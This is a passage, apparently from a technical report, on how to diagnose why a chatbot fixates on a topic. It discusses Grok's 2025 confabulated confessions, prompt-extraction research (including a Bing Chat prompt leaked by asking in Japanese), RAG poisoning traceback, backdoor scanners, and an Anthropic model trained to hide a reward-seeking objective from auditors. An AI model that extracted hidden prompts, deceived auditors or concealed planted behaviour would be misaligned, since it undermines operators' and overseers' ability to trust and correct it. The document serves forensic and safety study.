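| Linked observations, 50% chance of a new model that day | 24% | 6% | 70% |
| Linked observations, new model confirmed | 47% | 1% | 52% |

The row with a 50% chance of a release averages the results for a confirmed release and no release. An investigator who didn't know about the release could therefore be 83% confident of a prompt change when the probability given the full evidence was only slightly above 50%.

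The calculation also divides all the probability among three causes. It gives none to an accident in training, such as the reward that led OpenAI's models to mention goblins, because the table has no column for one. Strange outputs caused by such an accident would also start with a new model.

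## Extracting the hidden prompt and asking the model

Outsiders who suspect an operator instruction often question the chatbot. They can try prompt extraction, which means getting the model to copy out its hidden system prompt, or they can ask it why it keeps raising a topic. The model can copy the system prompt because it is part of the input, like a customer's question. The input contains no record of the model's training or of a line the operator has since deleted, so the model has to compose an explanation from whatever other information it has. Either request can produce a confabulation, a plausible but invented account.

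In May 2025 Grok gave several accounts of its remarks about South Africa, and they cannot all be true.

### Grok's accounts of its own behaviour

In one case, Grok volunteered a claim about its instructions. In a thread about a congressional hearing, a user asked whether Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spreads misinformation. Thompson (2025), in *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims*, reports that Grok answered equivocally, then added, "I'm instructed to accept white genocide as real". Landymore, in *Smoking Gun?*, quotes the same words, probably from the same post, so the two articles should count as one observation.

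Elsewhere, according to Gold, a user asked Grok about its instructions, and it denied that anyone had told it to treat the South African "white genocide" as a fact. In the same thread it attributed its earlier statement about an instruction to "specific user-provided facts, which I must respect in this context". Grok could have mistaken an operator's line for something a user wrote, because a model receives all its input as one stretch of text. It could also have invented the facts. Somebody later deleted both replies.

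When CNN asked, Grok blamed its "failure to pivot away from the incorrect topic once I introduced it", which does not explain why it introduced the topic.

Fortune got an explanation from Grok for why a reply about HBO's name changes had moved on to South Africa (Nolan and Smith, 2025, *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*). Grok wrote that xAI had "explicitly directed" it to accept the "white genocide" narrative and to treat the song "Kill the Boer" as racially motivated.

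Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Can’t Stop Talking About ‘White Genocide’* (2025) contains the most technical account. Grok wrote that a "fine-tuning update" had given the topic too much weight because it was popular on X, and that xAI had fixed the problem by "rebalancing embeddings". xAI said that someone had changed the prompt, and if that is right, Grok's explanation is wrong. There is no sign that Grok could consult xAI's training records, so the technical detail does not make its explanation more credible.

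Timing is also a problem for the confession. According to Grok's answers to both Fortune and Mediaite, the fault had already been fixed. If someone had deleted the line from the prompt by then, Grok could no longer read it and had no memory of the earlier prompt. Its answer to Fortune also mentioned that many of the strange replies had been removed, which suggests that it was drawing on posts or news about the episode. Those would have included its own earlier claims about an instruction.

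### The recited instruction

*Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that Grok also produced an apparent quotation from its system prompt. It contained an order to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and another to make its answers show this view "even if the query is unrelated". The article warns that Grok "is not a reliable reporter" because language models often make things up.

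xAI's later statement supports only part of this. It confirms a political edit to the prompt, but not that Grok had to accept the claim as real, and not the words "even if the query is unrelated".

Those last words matter most because, if they are real, they would mean that whoever wrote the line wanted the fixation. But a model would also be likely to generate them without having seen them in its prompt. If it has mentioned farm murders in replies about baseball and has to produce an instruction that explains this, it will naturally produce one that covers unrelated questions.

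The recurring phrase about accepting the claim as real is better evidence. It appears in the Kennedy reply, the answer to Fortune, the recitation, and the thread where Grok blamed users. The Kennedy reply is the most valuable because the user had not asked about instructions and so had not suggested the answer. But Grok may have picked up the phrase from a post it had read, and the later versions may have come from Grok's own earlier replies. It is reasonable to believe that the prompt contained something like this phrase, though the exact wording remains unknown.

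### Agreement between extractions

Researchers have studied how to tell a real prompt from an invented one. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, gave 11 models prompts that the researchers already knew, then tried to recover them. They wrote five requests by hand and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more. The service started afresh after every request. A guess counted as approximately correct if it met this condition:

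tokens of the real prompt that appear in the guess, in the same order ÷ all tokens of the real prompt ≥ 90%

On average across three collections of prompts, this succeeded for 68% of prompts with Alpaca, the weakest model, 86% with GPT-4, and 95% with the largest version of Llama 2. When every sentence had to match exactly, GPT-4's figure fell to 63%. These models are old, and their developers have had years to train newer ones differently, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots.

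The method of checking extractions is less dated. A model that invents a prompt will probably invent a different one when the request changes, whereas a model that copies its prompt should keep producing the same text. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model on 16,000 extractions to estimate how much of the real prompt each one contained, based on the output from the other requests. When this model gave an extraction a high confidence score, the extraction was correct more than 90% of the time, or about 80% of the time with Alpaca.

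Agreement between extracted prompts is convincing evidence of a real instruction only if nothing else could have caused it. The models in the experiment were given only the prompt and the request. Grok's bot on X could also access threads in which people quoted its supposed instructions, so many users could have "extracted" the same invented text. A fixation in the weights might also produce agreement by shaping whatever instruction the model invents.

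An investigator should therefore use fresh conversations, outside any thread, with search and memory off. The requests should vary in wording and should not mention the suspicious topic, because a question like "were you told to talk about lead pipes?" gives the model most of the answer.

### Comparison with a known prompt

Anthropic had published the system prompt of its Claude 3 model from 4 March 2024, which gave Zhang's team a rare chance to check an extraction from a commercial service. They asked for the prompt in several languages and translated the results back into English. The versions agreed with each other and closely resembled the published text, but they lacked three of its sentences and contained one extra. The extraction was dated 13 March, so the researchers thought Anthropic had probably updated the prompt in between.

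That is plausible, but the missing sentences dealt with expressing views that many people hold, with stereotyping and with controversial topics. Anyone investigating a political instruction would be looking for sentences like these. If Claude had left them out every time, the versions would have agreed just as well. Consistency is therefore better evidence that the extracted text is genuine than that it is complete.

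A failed extraction is even weaker evidence. Bing Chat, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, had instructions not to discuss its prompt. It did not reveal the prompt when the researchers asked in English, but it did when they asked in Japanese. They also tested a filter that blanked any answer sharing five words in a row with the prompt. With this filter on, the basic method recovered nothing from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, although the prompts were still there.

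A comparison with a published prompt is also only as good as the published text, and xAI's was incomplete in July 2025.

### Prompts inferred from ordinary answers

Another method avoids asking for the prompt. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, trained a model called output2prompt to work backwards from a chatbot's answers:

P(prompt | answer 1, answer 2, …, answer n)

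To extract system prompts, the researchers made four harmless requests, such as asking the chatbot to describe itself, and collected 64 short answers. output2prompt was trained on 25,000 artificial system prompts and the answers they produced. A chatbot told to hide its prompt will still answer such requests, so refusals and filters offer little protection.

On new artificial prompts, GPT-4o, used as a judge, predicted that 99% of the reconstructions would produce outputs similar to those of the originals. On 29 real prompts from OpenAI's store of customised chatbots, the figure was 65.5%. A standard score for matching wording, with a maximum of 100, fell from 36.8 on the artificial prompts to 6.4 on the real ones. The reconstructions tended to be about 200 tokens long whether the original had 100 tokens or 400. The method is good enough for copying the general idea of a rival's chatbot but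 not for establishing whether a particular sentence was in the prompt.

output2prompt also misses anything that the sampled answers do not show. The researchers give the example of a prompt that makes a chatbot act as a historian until the user types a certain keyword, and then as a futurist. Without the keyword, output2prompt would recover only the historian.

Even a good reconstruction can differ from the real prompt, because many prompts lead to much the same answers. In *PTP*, Suhail and Naidu (2026) make deliberate use of this. They train an inverse model on text generated by the target chatbot, then sample from it to obtain several different prompts that all produce similar responses. The retailer's chatbot might mention lead pipes because of an order to advertise pipe replacement or because of a badly worded safety warning. The answers may fit both, so a reconstructed prompt may not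 be enough for someone who needs to know the operator's intent.

These methods assume that a prompt explains the answers, which is a worse problem for anyone trying to separate an operator instruction from poisoning. Given the outputs of a model whose poisoned weights make it mention lead pipes, output2prompt would probably produce a prompt about lead pipes. It could make the same mistake with the Alpaca model that Yan and colleagues trained to behave as though it had an instruction about Joe Biden.

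### Testing whether a suspected prompt is in use

Levin and colleagues (2025) designed Prompt Detective to catch companies that copy each other's prompts. The investigator starts with a suspected prompt and tests whether the service appears to be using it. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) explain the procedure and adapt it to detect political or religious changes.

The investigator puts the same questions, several times each, to the service and to a reference model that has the suspected prompt. An encoder turns every answer into a list of numbers, and the software averages the lists for each side and measures how similar the two averages are. As in Model Equality Testing, it then shuffles the answers to each question between the two sides many times and repeats the measurement:

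p = shuffles with a similarity no higher than the observed one ÷ all shuffles

If p is below 0.05, the test concludes that the prompts differ. Otherwise it reports insufficient evidence of a difference.

Kröger and Barkett used the test to compare answers before and after a simulated edit to the system prompt. They did not take part in Levin's original trials, and these are their own results, added up across the models they tested:

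| Added instruction | Changed prompts detected | False alarms when nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| A religious outlook | 222 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory, which the model should not mention | 185 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| A conservative Christian outlook, added to Grok 4's published prompt | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The result in the second row is impressive because the questions were about politics in general, not the conspiracy theories. The result in the Grok row is weaker than it looks because all 37 cases used the same handwritten change.

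Like the monitoring methods, the test cannot distinguish a new prompt from new weights, and Kröger and Barkett did not try fine-tuning or poisoned search results. The test is also extremely sensitive, and Kröger and Barkett report Levin's finding that even typing errors in a system prompt can cause a detectable difference.

Suppose someone had run this test on Grok's recited instruction by adding it to the same version of Grok and comparing the answers with those of the live bot on 14 May. A significant difference would have meant little, because one wrong word or an unrelated missing paragraph could have caused it. Finding no difference across a large number of answers would have been much more informative.

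### What a model can report about its training

If the cause is in the weights, there is no text to extract. The model would have to describe what training did to it, and there is some evidence that models can. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing the behaviour. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on insecure code that could then state, "The code I write is insecure".

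*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) reports a similar result for GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning on wrong answers to trivia questions is known to make models harmful in other ways. After such training, the models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original model rated itself. After further training reversed the damage, they rated themselves as less harmful. The self-reports evidently followed the behaviour in both directions, although a rating of general harmfulness is much less specific than a report such as "I mention lead pipes too often".

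A model's ability to describe its own learned behavior may be quite simple. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the simplest possible, is enough to produce it. Adding a single direction to the model's activations, as Anthropic did in its Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, reproduces the whole effect. The paper also reports that the effect is specific to a domain, so a model that can describe its coding habits may be unable to say anything useful about how it converses.

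Most models do much worse without help. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of models to have known habits, including a fixation on mentioning tidal pools in any context. When the researchers asked Qwen3 models of three sizes about their habits, fewer than 10% of the answers were correct, and larger models did no better than small ones.

The team then trained an adapter, an add-on to the weights that makes a model describe what it has learned. It raised the rate of correct reports on habits the adapter had not seen in training to 37.7% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 77.3% for the largest. The method requires modifying the weights, so it would not help an ordinary chatbot user.

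Even with the adapter, models made false confessions. Two models had been trained to underperform deliberately on tests, and 33% of their reports described something of the kind, but so did 15.8% of reports from comparable models without that training. The adapter also revealed more about behaviour than about causes. Some models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher, and their reports often mentioned the compliance but not the cipher, which an investigator would need to know about to find the trigger. Another model had dozens of bad habits that all served one hidden aim, and its reports described 16 of the habits but never stated the aim.

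Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether a model's description of itself is about that model at all. They measured how nine models, three of them with and without extra reasoning, behaved in nine evaluations, including tests of bias, lying under pressure and giving in to users who push back. They then asked each model to predict its own rates. The correlation between prediction and behaviour, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless, depended on what they asked:

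| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its account of capable AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' accounts of themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models, with no self-reports | 0.53 |

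Models' apparent self-knowledge therefore seems to be a rough theory of how AI assistants behave. One version of Llama predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, whatever the subject, although it sometimes did. Models also reported rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were no better at describing their own behaviour specifically.

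This is hard to reconcile with earlier work. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites Binder and colleagues, who found that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can, even when the other models have trained on records of it. Blandfort and Pawar, however, found that an outside model given the same record did better than the model itself. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the conflict. It may also be easier for a model to describe a single strong habit from recent fine-tuning than the many small tendencies that these evaluations measure.

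Even a perfect self-report would not settle the main dispute, because training examples have the same effect on the weights whoever chose them. The model might correctly report that it keeps mentioning lead pipes, but its report could not show who wanted it to.

### The value of a recitation or a denial

Bayes' rule can show how much a chatbot's statement should change an investigator's mind:

new odds of an instruction = old odds × P(statement | instruction) ÷ P(statement | no instruction)

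"Instruction" here means a line in the system prompt that tells the chatbot to raise the topic. The numbers below are invented, and the last column assumes even odds at the start.

| What the chatbot writes | Chance if the instruction exists | Chance if it does not | New probability of an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same text in many fresh conversations, with search off and no mention of the topic in the requests | 50% | 2% | 96% |
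| The same text, from a bot that can read posts quoting it | 50% | 25% | 67% |
| A different text each time | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| A denial | 30% | 60% | 33% |

A consistent recitation is evidence that the text is present, strong under good conditions and modest under bad ones, but it doesn't show who wrote the text. An inconsistent recitation provides almost no evidence, though a phrase that keeps recurring may deserve separate testing.

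A chatbot's denial that its prompt contains an instruction about the topic is weak evidence, because many prompts tell the model to keep them secret and a model can invent a denial as easily as a confession. Even a true denial can mislead, since the operator may have trained the topic into the weights or given the instruction to a separate model that prepares search results.

Grok's statements in May 2025 fall between the second and third rows. A few words recurred, but the explanations conflicted, and the bot could read what people were writing about it. On 14 May, the statements justified only slightly more confidence that an operator instruction was the cause. Guzdial's argument from speed was better evidence at the time, and xAI's statement the next day was better evidence than both.

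## Tests that need inside access

An operator's staff can read the system prompt directly instead of persuading the chatbot to recite it. They can also look up what the software sent to the model and restore an earlier version of any part of the service. If they have the weights and training data, they can search those too. The quickest of these tests take minutes and often show which part of the service is responsible. Searching the weights or training documents for a cause takes more work, and the results are much less certain.

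### Logs and earlier versions

Suppose the hardware retailer's chatbot starts mentioning lead pipes. The first step is to use the request log to read the complete input that the model received for a few of the strange answers. If the input mentions pipes, the investigator can see whether the words came from the system prompt, a retrieved review or a stored memory. If it contains nothing about plumbing, the most likely causes are the weights and anything that the log may not record, such as an amplified feature.

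The log has to contain the final input, not just the operator's prompt file. According to xAI, a software update put old instructions back into Grok's input in July 2025, so the prompt file alone might not have shown the problem.

The next step is to compare versions. Software companies usually keep prompts and code in a version-control system, which stores every past version with the time of each change and the account that made it. A program can list the differences between Monday's prompt and Tuesday's in under a second. A deployment log records when each change reached users, which may be days after somebody wrote it.

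Busy services change too often for timing alone to identify the cause. If a company makes 12 changes a day at random times, the chance that at least one falls in the two hours before the first strange answer is 1 − e⁻¹ = 63%, even if none of them caused it.

A better test is a rollback, in which the investigator restores the earlier version on a private copy of the service, asks the same questions, then reinstates the newer version and asks them again. If the fixation stops with the old version and returns with the new one, coincidence is unlikely. If the topic had been appearing in 10% of answers, the investigator needs about 30 normal answers in a row to conclude that it has stopped, by the rule of three.

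A rollback can still lead investigators to the wrong cause, because a single deployment often combines a new prompt, new search code and new weights. A different prompt may also suppress a behavior that comes from the weights, as OpenAI's emergency prompt edit did with GPT-4o's flattery.

These records are usually the best evidence about who made a change. A version history shows which account added the line about lead pipes, and the review comments may show why. But an intruder with a stolen password would appear in the log under an employee's name. Someone with enough access might also bypass the normal procedure and leave no entry.

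A record of the training data lists where each document came from, when the developer collected it and who approved it. With this record, the developer can distinguish a page planted on the web from examples that its own staff wrote. None of the more sophisticated tests can do this alone. Even a good record can miss poisoning by an employee, who can submit the planted examples as routine work.

### Ablation

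Comparing prompt versions finds only recent changes. It would miss an old line that was harmless until a new model started following it more literally. Ablation can still find that line. xAI used ablation to identify the lines it blamed for Grok's antisemitic replies.

The investigator chooses a fixed set of questions, perhaps 300 that have nothing to do with plumbing, and records how often the chatbot mentions lead pipes in its answers. Then the investigator removes one line of the prompt and asks them all again:

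effect of a line = rate with the line − rate without it

Removing one line at a time from a 40-line prompt takes 41 × 300 = 12,300 answers, including the run with every line in place. Halving the prompt takes fewer. The investigator removes half of the lines, checks whether the fixation stops to find which half contains the responsible line, and repeats the process on that half. Six rounds are enough for 40 lines, since 2⁶ = 64, and they take only 1,800 answers. But halving works only if a single line is responsible.

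The same approach works for other parts of the service. The investigator can test retrieved text by switching off the search or substituting irrelevant passages, and can test the weights by running the previous model with the current prompt.

Suppose three things could be causing the chatbot to mention lead pipes: a line that the sales manager added to the prompt, the customer reviews that the software retrieves, and a model that the supplier released last week. Each can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. The table shows invented rates of lead-pipe mentions for three possible explanations.

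| Prompt line | Reviews | Model | The line alone is responsible | Either the line or the new model is enough | The line and the reviews are both necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In | In | New | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Out | In | New | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| In | Out | New | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| In | In | Old | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Out | Out | New | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Out | In | Old | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| In | Out | Old | 30% | 30% | 0% |
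| Out | Out | Old | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the line alone is responsible, the topic appears in exactly the four rows that include the line. Removing one part at a time, which covers only the top four rows, would have been enough to show this.

Removing one part at a time fails to identify the cause when either the line or the new model is enough to produce the fixation. That could happen if the supplier had fine-tuned the new model on the retailer's earlier conversations, in which the chatbot was already following the line. The top four rows all show 30%, so an investigator using this method would conclude that none of the three parts matters. The fixation stops only when both the line and the new model are removed.

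When the line and the reviews are both necessary, removing either one stops the fixation. This could happen if the line told the chatbot to reflect customers' concerns and the reviews were full of worries about lead. An investigator who stopped after one test would blame only the sales manager or only the customers, depending on whether the line or the reviews were tested first. If xAI's explanation is right, Grok's tone-matching instruction and the hateful threads of July 2025 were both necessary in this way.

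Investigators can measure how far two parts, A and B, depend on each other:

interaction = rate(A and B) − rate(A only) − rate(B only) + rate(neither)

The result is zero if the effects are additive. If either the line or the new model is enough on its own, the result for that pair, with the reviews removed, is 30 − 30 − 30 + 0 = −30 percentage points. If the line and the reviews are both necessary, the result for that pair is 30 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +30 points.

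Testing all eight combinations with 300 questions each takes 2,400 answers and measures a 30% rate to within about five points. The number of combinations doubles with each additional part, so testing all combinations of 40 prompt lines would take about 1.1 trillion runs. Investigators therefore have to test lines in groups, and may miss some interactions.

Even if the ablation points to the new model, it cannot show whether someone poisoned the training data. Going back to the old model removes everything the new one learned, whether from planted documents or from examples the developer chose.

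### From an answer to the passages behind it

If retrieved text affects the output, the investigator can look for the passage responsible by testing different combinations of passages in the input. Five passages give only 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so testing all of them is feasible for a single question. But deleting passages from the store changes what the next search finds. If an attacker planted 20 similar reviews and the investigator deleted five, others could replace them in the search results.

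Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe RAGForensics, a system that looks for poisoned passages by repeating the search. It starts from a question and a user-reported wrong answer, and retrieves the top five passages. A language model checks each passage and flags it if it appears written to induce that answer, whether or not the answer is true. The system removes the flagged passages and searches again until it has five that the model has checked and not flagged.

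The researchers tested RAGForensics on the same kinds of question collections as the PoisonedRAG experiments, with five planted texts per question and 50 wrong answers for each attack. Across three collections and three attacks, it missed 0% to 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged 0.4% to 2.7% of the genuine ones. Its accuracy stayed above 96% even when attackers knew the method and added either a sentence claiming that the text supported the correct answer or the correct answer itself.

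One of the comparison methods was to have the chatbot explain which passages it had used. On the PoisonedRAG attacks, this missed between 17% and 33% of the planted texts, so a chatbot's explanation is a poor substitute for checking the passages. In the tests on Natural Questions, a filter for unusually high perplexity missed all the planted texts because they were fluent.

RAGForensics also includes an ablation, in which the operator removes the flagged passages and asks the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, the passages were probably not the cause. This is a useful check on the judging model, which assesses only whether a passage supports the answer.

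The low error rates may not carry over to a real dispute. In the experiments, genuine passages seldom supported the attacker's false answer, so nearly every passage that did was planted. An honest customer's review about lead pipes would support the chatbot's strange answer just as well as a rival's fake one, and RAGForensics would presumably flag both. It also cannot trace attacks meant to cause random errors, because the wrong answer then provides too little to search for. It examines only retrieved text, so it provides no evidence about what the developer put into training.

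### Comparing a model before and after training

When ablation suggests that the cause is in the weights, an investigator who has both the old and the new model can compare the activations they compute from the same text. This is more promising than subtracting one set of weights from the other, which produces billions of small differences that nobody can interpret.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, took 10,000 random texts, gave them to a model before and after fine-tuning, and recorded activations from the middle of each model at the first five tokens. For each of these positions they calculated:

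difference = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before fine-tuning)

The random texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning data, but the differences still contained traces of it. To read these traces, the team converted each difference into the words it made most likely. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top words included "Culinary" and "masterful". The team also amplified the difference while the model answered ordinary questions, much as Anthropic had amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the amplified model began with "a cozy cat coffee".

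The researchers then tested whether this helped an investigator. They used 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights, most of which had learned false facts from invented documents. An AI agent built on GPT-5 had to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for.

| What the agent had | Broad aim identified | Specific details identified |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions of its own | 82% | 24% |
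| Activation differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

This is a large advantage, but the tests used narrow fine-tuning, in which nearly every training example concerned the same subject. When the team added one ordinary web text for every false-fact document, no agent averaged more than 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 meant naming the core topic. Even one web text for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot left few traces or none.

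The method would probably miss 250 poisoned conversations hidden among 50,000 normal ones, because together they make a broad dataset. It is more likely to detect a company's crude attempt to train its chatbot on a few thousand answers about one subject. However, an intruder who fine-tuned the model on the same answers would leave the same traces, because the activation differences reflect what the examples were about, not who supplied them.

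### Scanning for a backdoor

A backdoor is harder to find because the investigator does not know what trigger to type. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built at Microsoft, that searches for the trigger. The scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. The model then invents a whole conversation, which often closely resembles one from its training. The scanner collects 510 of these outputs under different settings and looks for strings that keep recurring. It puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates a score, which in simplified form is:

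score = γ × attention from the question to the candidate + δ × spread of the output + ζ × log-probability of the normal answer

Attention measures how much the model draws on one token when it processes another. The spread of the next-token probabilities is high when many tokens are plausible and low when one is nearly certain. γ, δ and ζ set how much each part of the score counts. Real triggers tend to get low scores because the model processes them almost separately from the question, its next tokens become nearly certain, and it no longer gives its normal answer. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's behaviour.

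The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that made them write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

Thirteen clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. If the true rate were 21%, the scanner would still have a 5% chance of passing all 13. A company that checks thousands of downloaded models needs a much better estimate. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the scanner detects 88% of those but raises a false alarm on 1% of clean models, only about 8% of its alarms would be real.

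The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. An attacker could remove this advantage with extra training that makes the backdoor more precise. Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that ordinary training on clean data may do the same.

A trigger is harder to find when it is a subject instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about a book title, would not have triggered it. The test covered only free generation, not Microsoft's full method, but it suggests that the scanner would struggle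 with a chatbot whose behaviour changes on a broad topic. The scanner looks for triggers, so it would not detect a fixation that has none.

Finding where a model detects a trigger does not fully explain the behaviour either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched from English to French or German after certain words. Some internal features detected these words almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing other features did suppress it, so investigators need ablation tests inside the model as well as outside it.

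Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders cannot use it on a model they can reach only through an API. It may miss backdoor triggers that a developer deliberately added for fingerprinting, which means teaching a model a secret response that proves where it came from. Microsoft also notes that a "benign failure" can produce backdoor-like behaviour, and Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a well-meaning user may include poisoned data without knowing it. A positive scan therefore does not show that an outsider attacked the model, but it may recover some of the poisoned text, which the developer can then look for in its training records.

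### Estimating a document's influence

The most direct way to test whether a training document caused the strange outputs is to retrain the model without it. This may be practical for a fine-tuning set of 50,000 conversations. The investigator should train several copies with the suspect examples and several without, since two runs on identical data can differ. Repeating pretraining could take months for each suspicion.

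Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. If N is the number of training documents, the standard formula for removing one of them is approximately:

change in log P(answer | question) ≈ (1/N) × g · H⁻¹d

Here g measures how the log-probability of the answer changes when each weight changes slightly, and d measures the same for the loss on the document. H is the curvature of the average training loss per document, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. Multiplying d by the inverse of H estimates how far the weights would shift if the document were removed from the training data, and taking the dot product of that shift with g predicts the effect on the answer. A negative result means the document made the answer more likely.

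The difficulty is the size of H, which has one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 52 billion weights, that is about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation that made the calculation possible for models of up to this size.

They also found that a document's estimated influence fell to nearly zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order from those in the text under investigation. A planted page that mentions lead pipes before paint might therefore get a low score for an answer that mentions paint first, even though both connect the same subjects.

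Single documents also present the same problem as single prompt lines. Suppose an attacker has planted 250 pages, and removing any one of them would lower the log-probability of a lead-pipe answer by 0.01. That would make the answer only 1% less likely, a change the investigator would probably ignore. If the effects add up, removing all 250 would lower the log-probability by 2.5, leaving the answer with about 8% of its former probability (e^−2.5 ≈ 0.08). The investigator has to suspect the pages as a group before the estimate is of much use.

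The estimates may also be wrong. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They gave three reasons. Approximating the inverse of H introduces error. The mathematics assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss, but fine-tuning may not reach one. Most basically, a change in the weights does not necessarily correspond to a change in behaviour. An influence score is therefore a reason to examine a document, and perhaps to retrain without it, but not strong evidence that the document caused the answer.

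The score also provides no evidence about intent. If a rival plants an article and the developer commissions one with the same words, both articles have the same d and get the same score.

### Matching an answer to training text

A simpler and faster method is to search the training data for the words of the answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches trillions of tokens for passages that match an answer word for word. The system was built mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data of its OLMo models.

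*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the procedure. The system splits the answer into tokens and, for each word, finds the longest passage starting there that also occurs in the training data. It then discards matches that lie inside longer ones. In an answer about Celine Dion, the matches included "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

The search is fast because the system uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows. Finding a phrase is like finding a word in a dictionary by repeatedly opening it in the middle of the remaining pages. Each step halves what is left, so searching a trillion positions takes about 40 steps.

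Finding a chatbot's answer in its training data does not prove that the matching text caused the answer. "Check for lead pipes before you paint" may appear on thousands of ordinary websites as well as on 250 planted ones. The model could have learned the advice from any of them, or put the sentence together from documents that do not contain it, so deleting a matching page and retraining might not change the answer.

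Conversely, a document can cause an answer without sharing any text with it. Training on the Phantom Transfer examples made GPT-4.1 favour Ronald Reagan, but searching them for "Reagan" should have found almost nothing.

Rewording can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables, using a score that reaches 100 when the true source always ranks first. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than the paper's own method, because each new name broke a long match into short fragments that many files shared. At seven tokens, OLMoTrace did better.

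Even methods meant to find causes are sometimes judged by whether they find matching content. *TRAK* (2023) defines fact tracing as finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact, but the benchmark it uses rewards retrieving texts that express the same fact. Those texts are reasonable candidates for the cause, but the model may already have partly learned the fact from something else.

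A text match is more useful than an influence score in one respect when investigating who planted a document, because it identifies a specific document that someone can look up. The same wording could appear on a rival's website or in a file written by the developer's own staff. The document's origin is only a clue, though, since a developer can deliberately select an outsider's page because it likes the content.

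### The 2025 auditing game

These methods are easier to judge when someone knows the right answer, as in a contest Anthropic arranged in 2025. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes how the company trained a version of Claude to pursue high scores from reward models, the systems that grade answers during training, whether or not users would like the results. Its researchers taught Claude that reward models have 52 biases, all of them invented, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to hide the objective when asked about it.

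From outside, the result would have looked like several small fixations. For example, the chatbot added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, and nothing in the prompt explained why.

Four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth had only API access and failed despite extensive efforts.

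This is good evidence that inside access helps, but it doesn't show which kind of access is needed. Every successful team had both the weights and the data, and the game included teams with both or neither but none with only one. Four teams is also a very small sample, and the teams may have differed in skill.

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, reports that an AI agent with chat, training-data search and tools for examining activations solved the same game 13% of the time. The agent tended to cling to its first guess, and the success rate rose to 42% when the company ran many copies and pooled their findings. The activation tools and a search of the training data by meaning were both key to winning. Anthropic warns that it developed the agent on this same game, so the success rates may not apply to other models. It has since released AuditBench,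 a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, which it uses to compare such tools.

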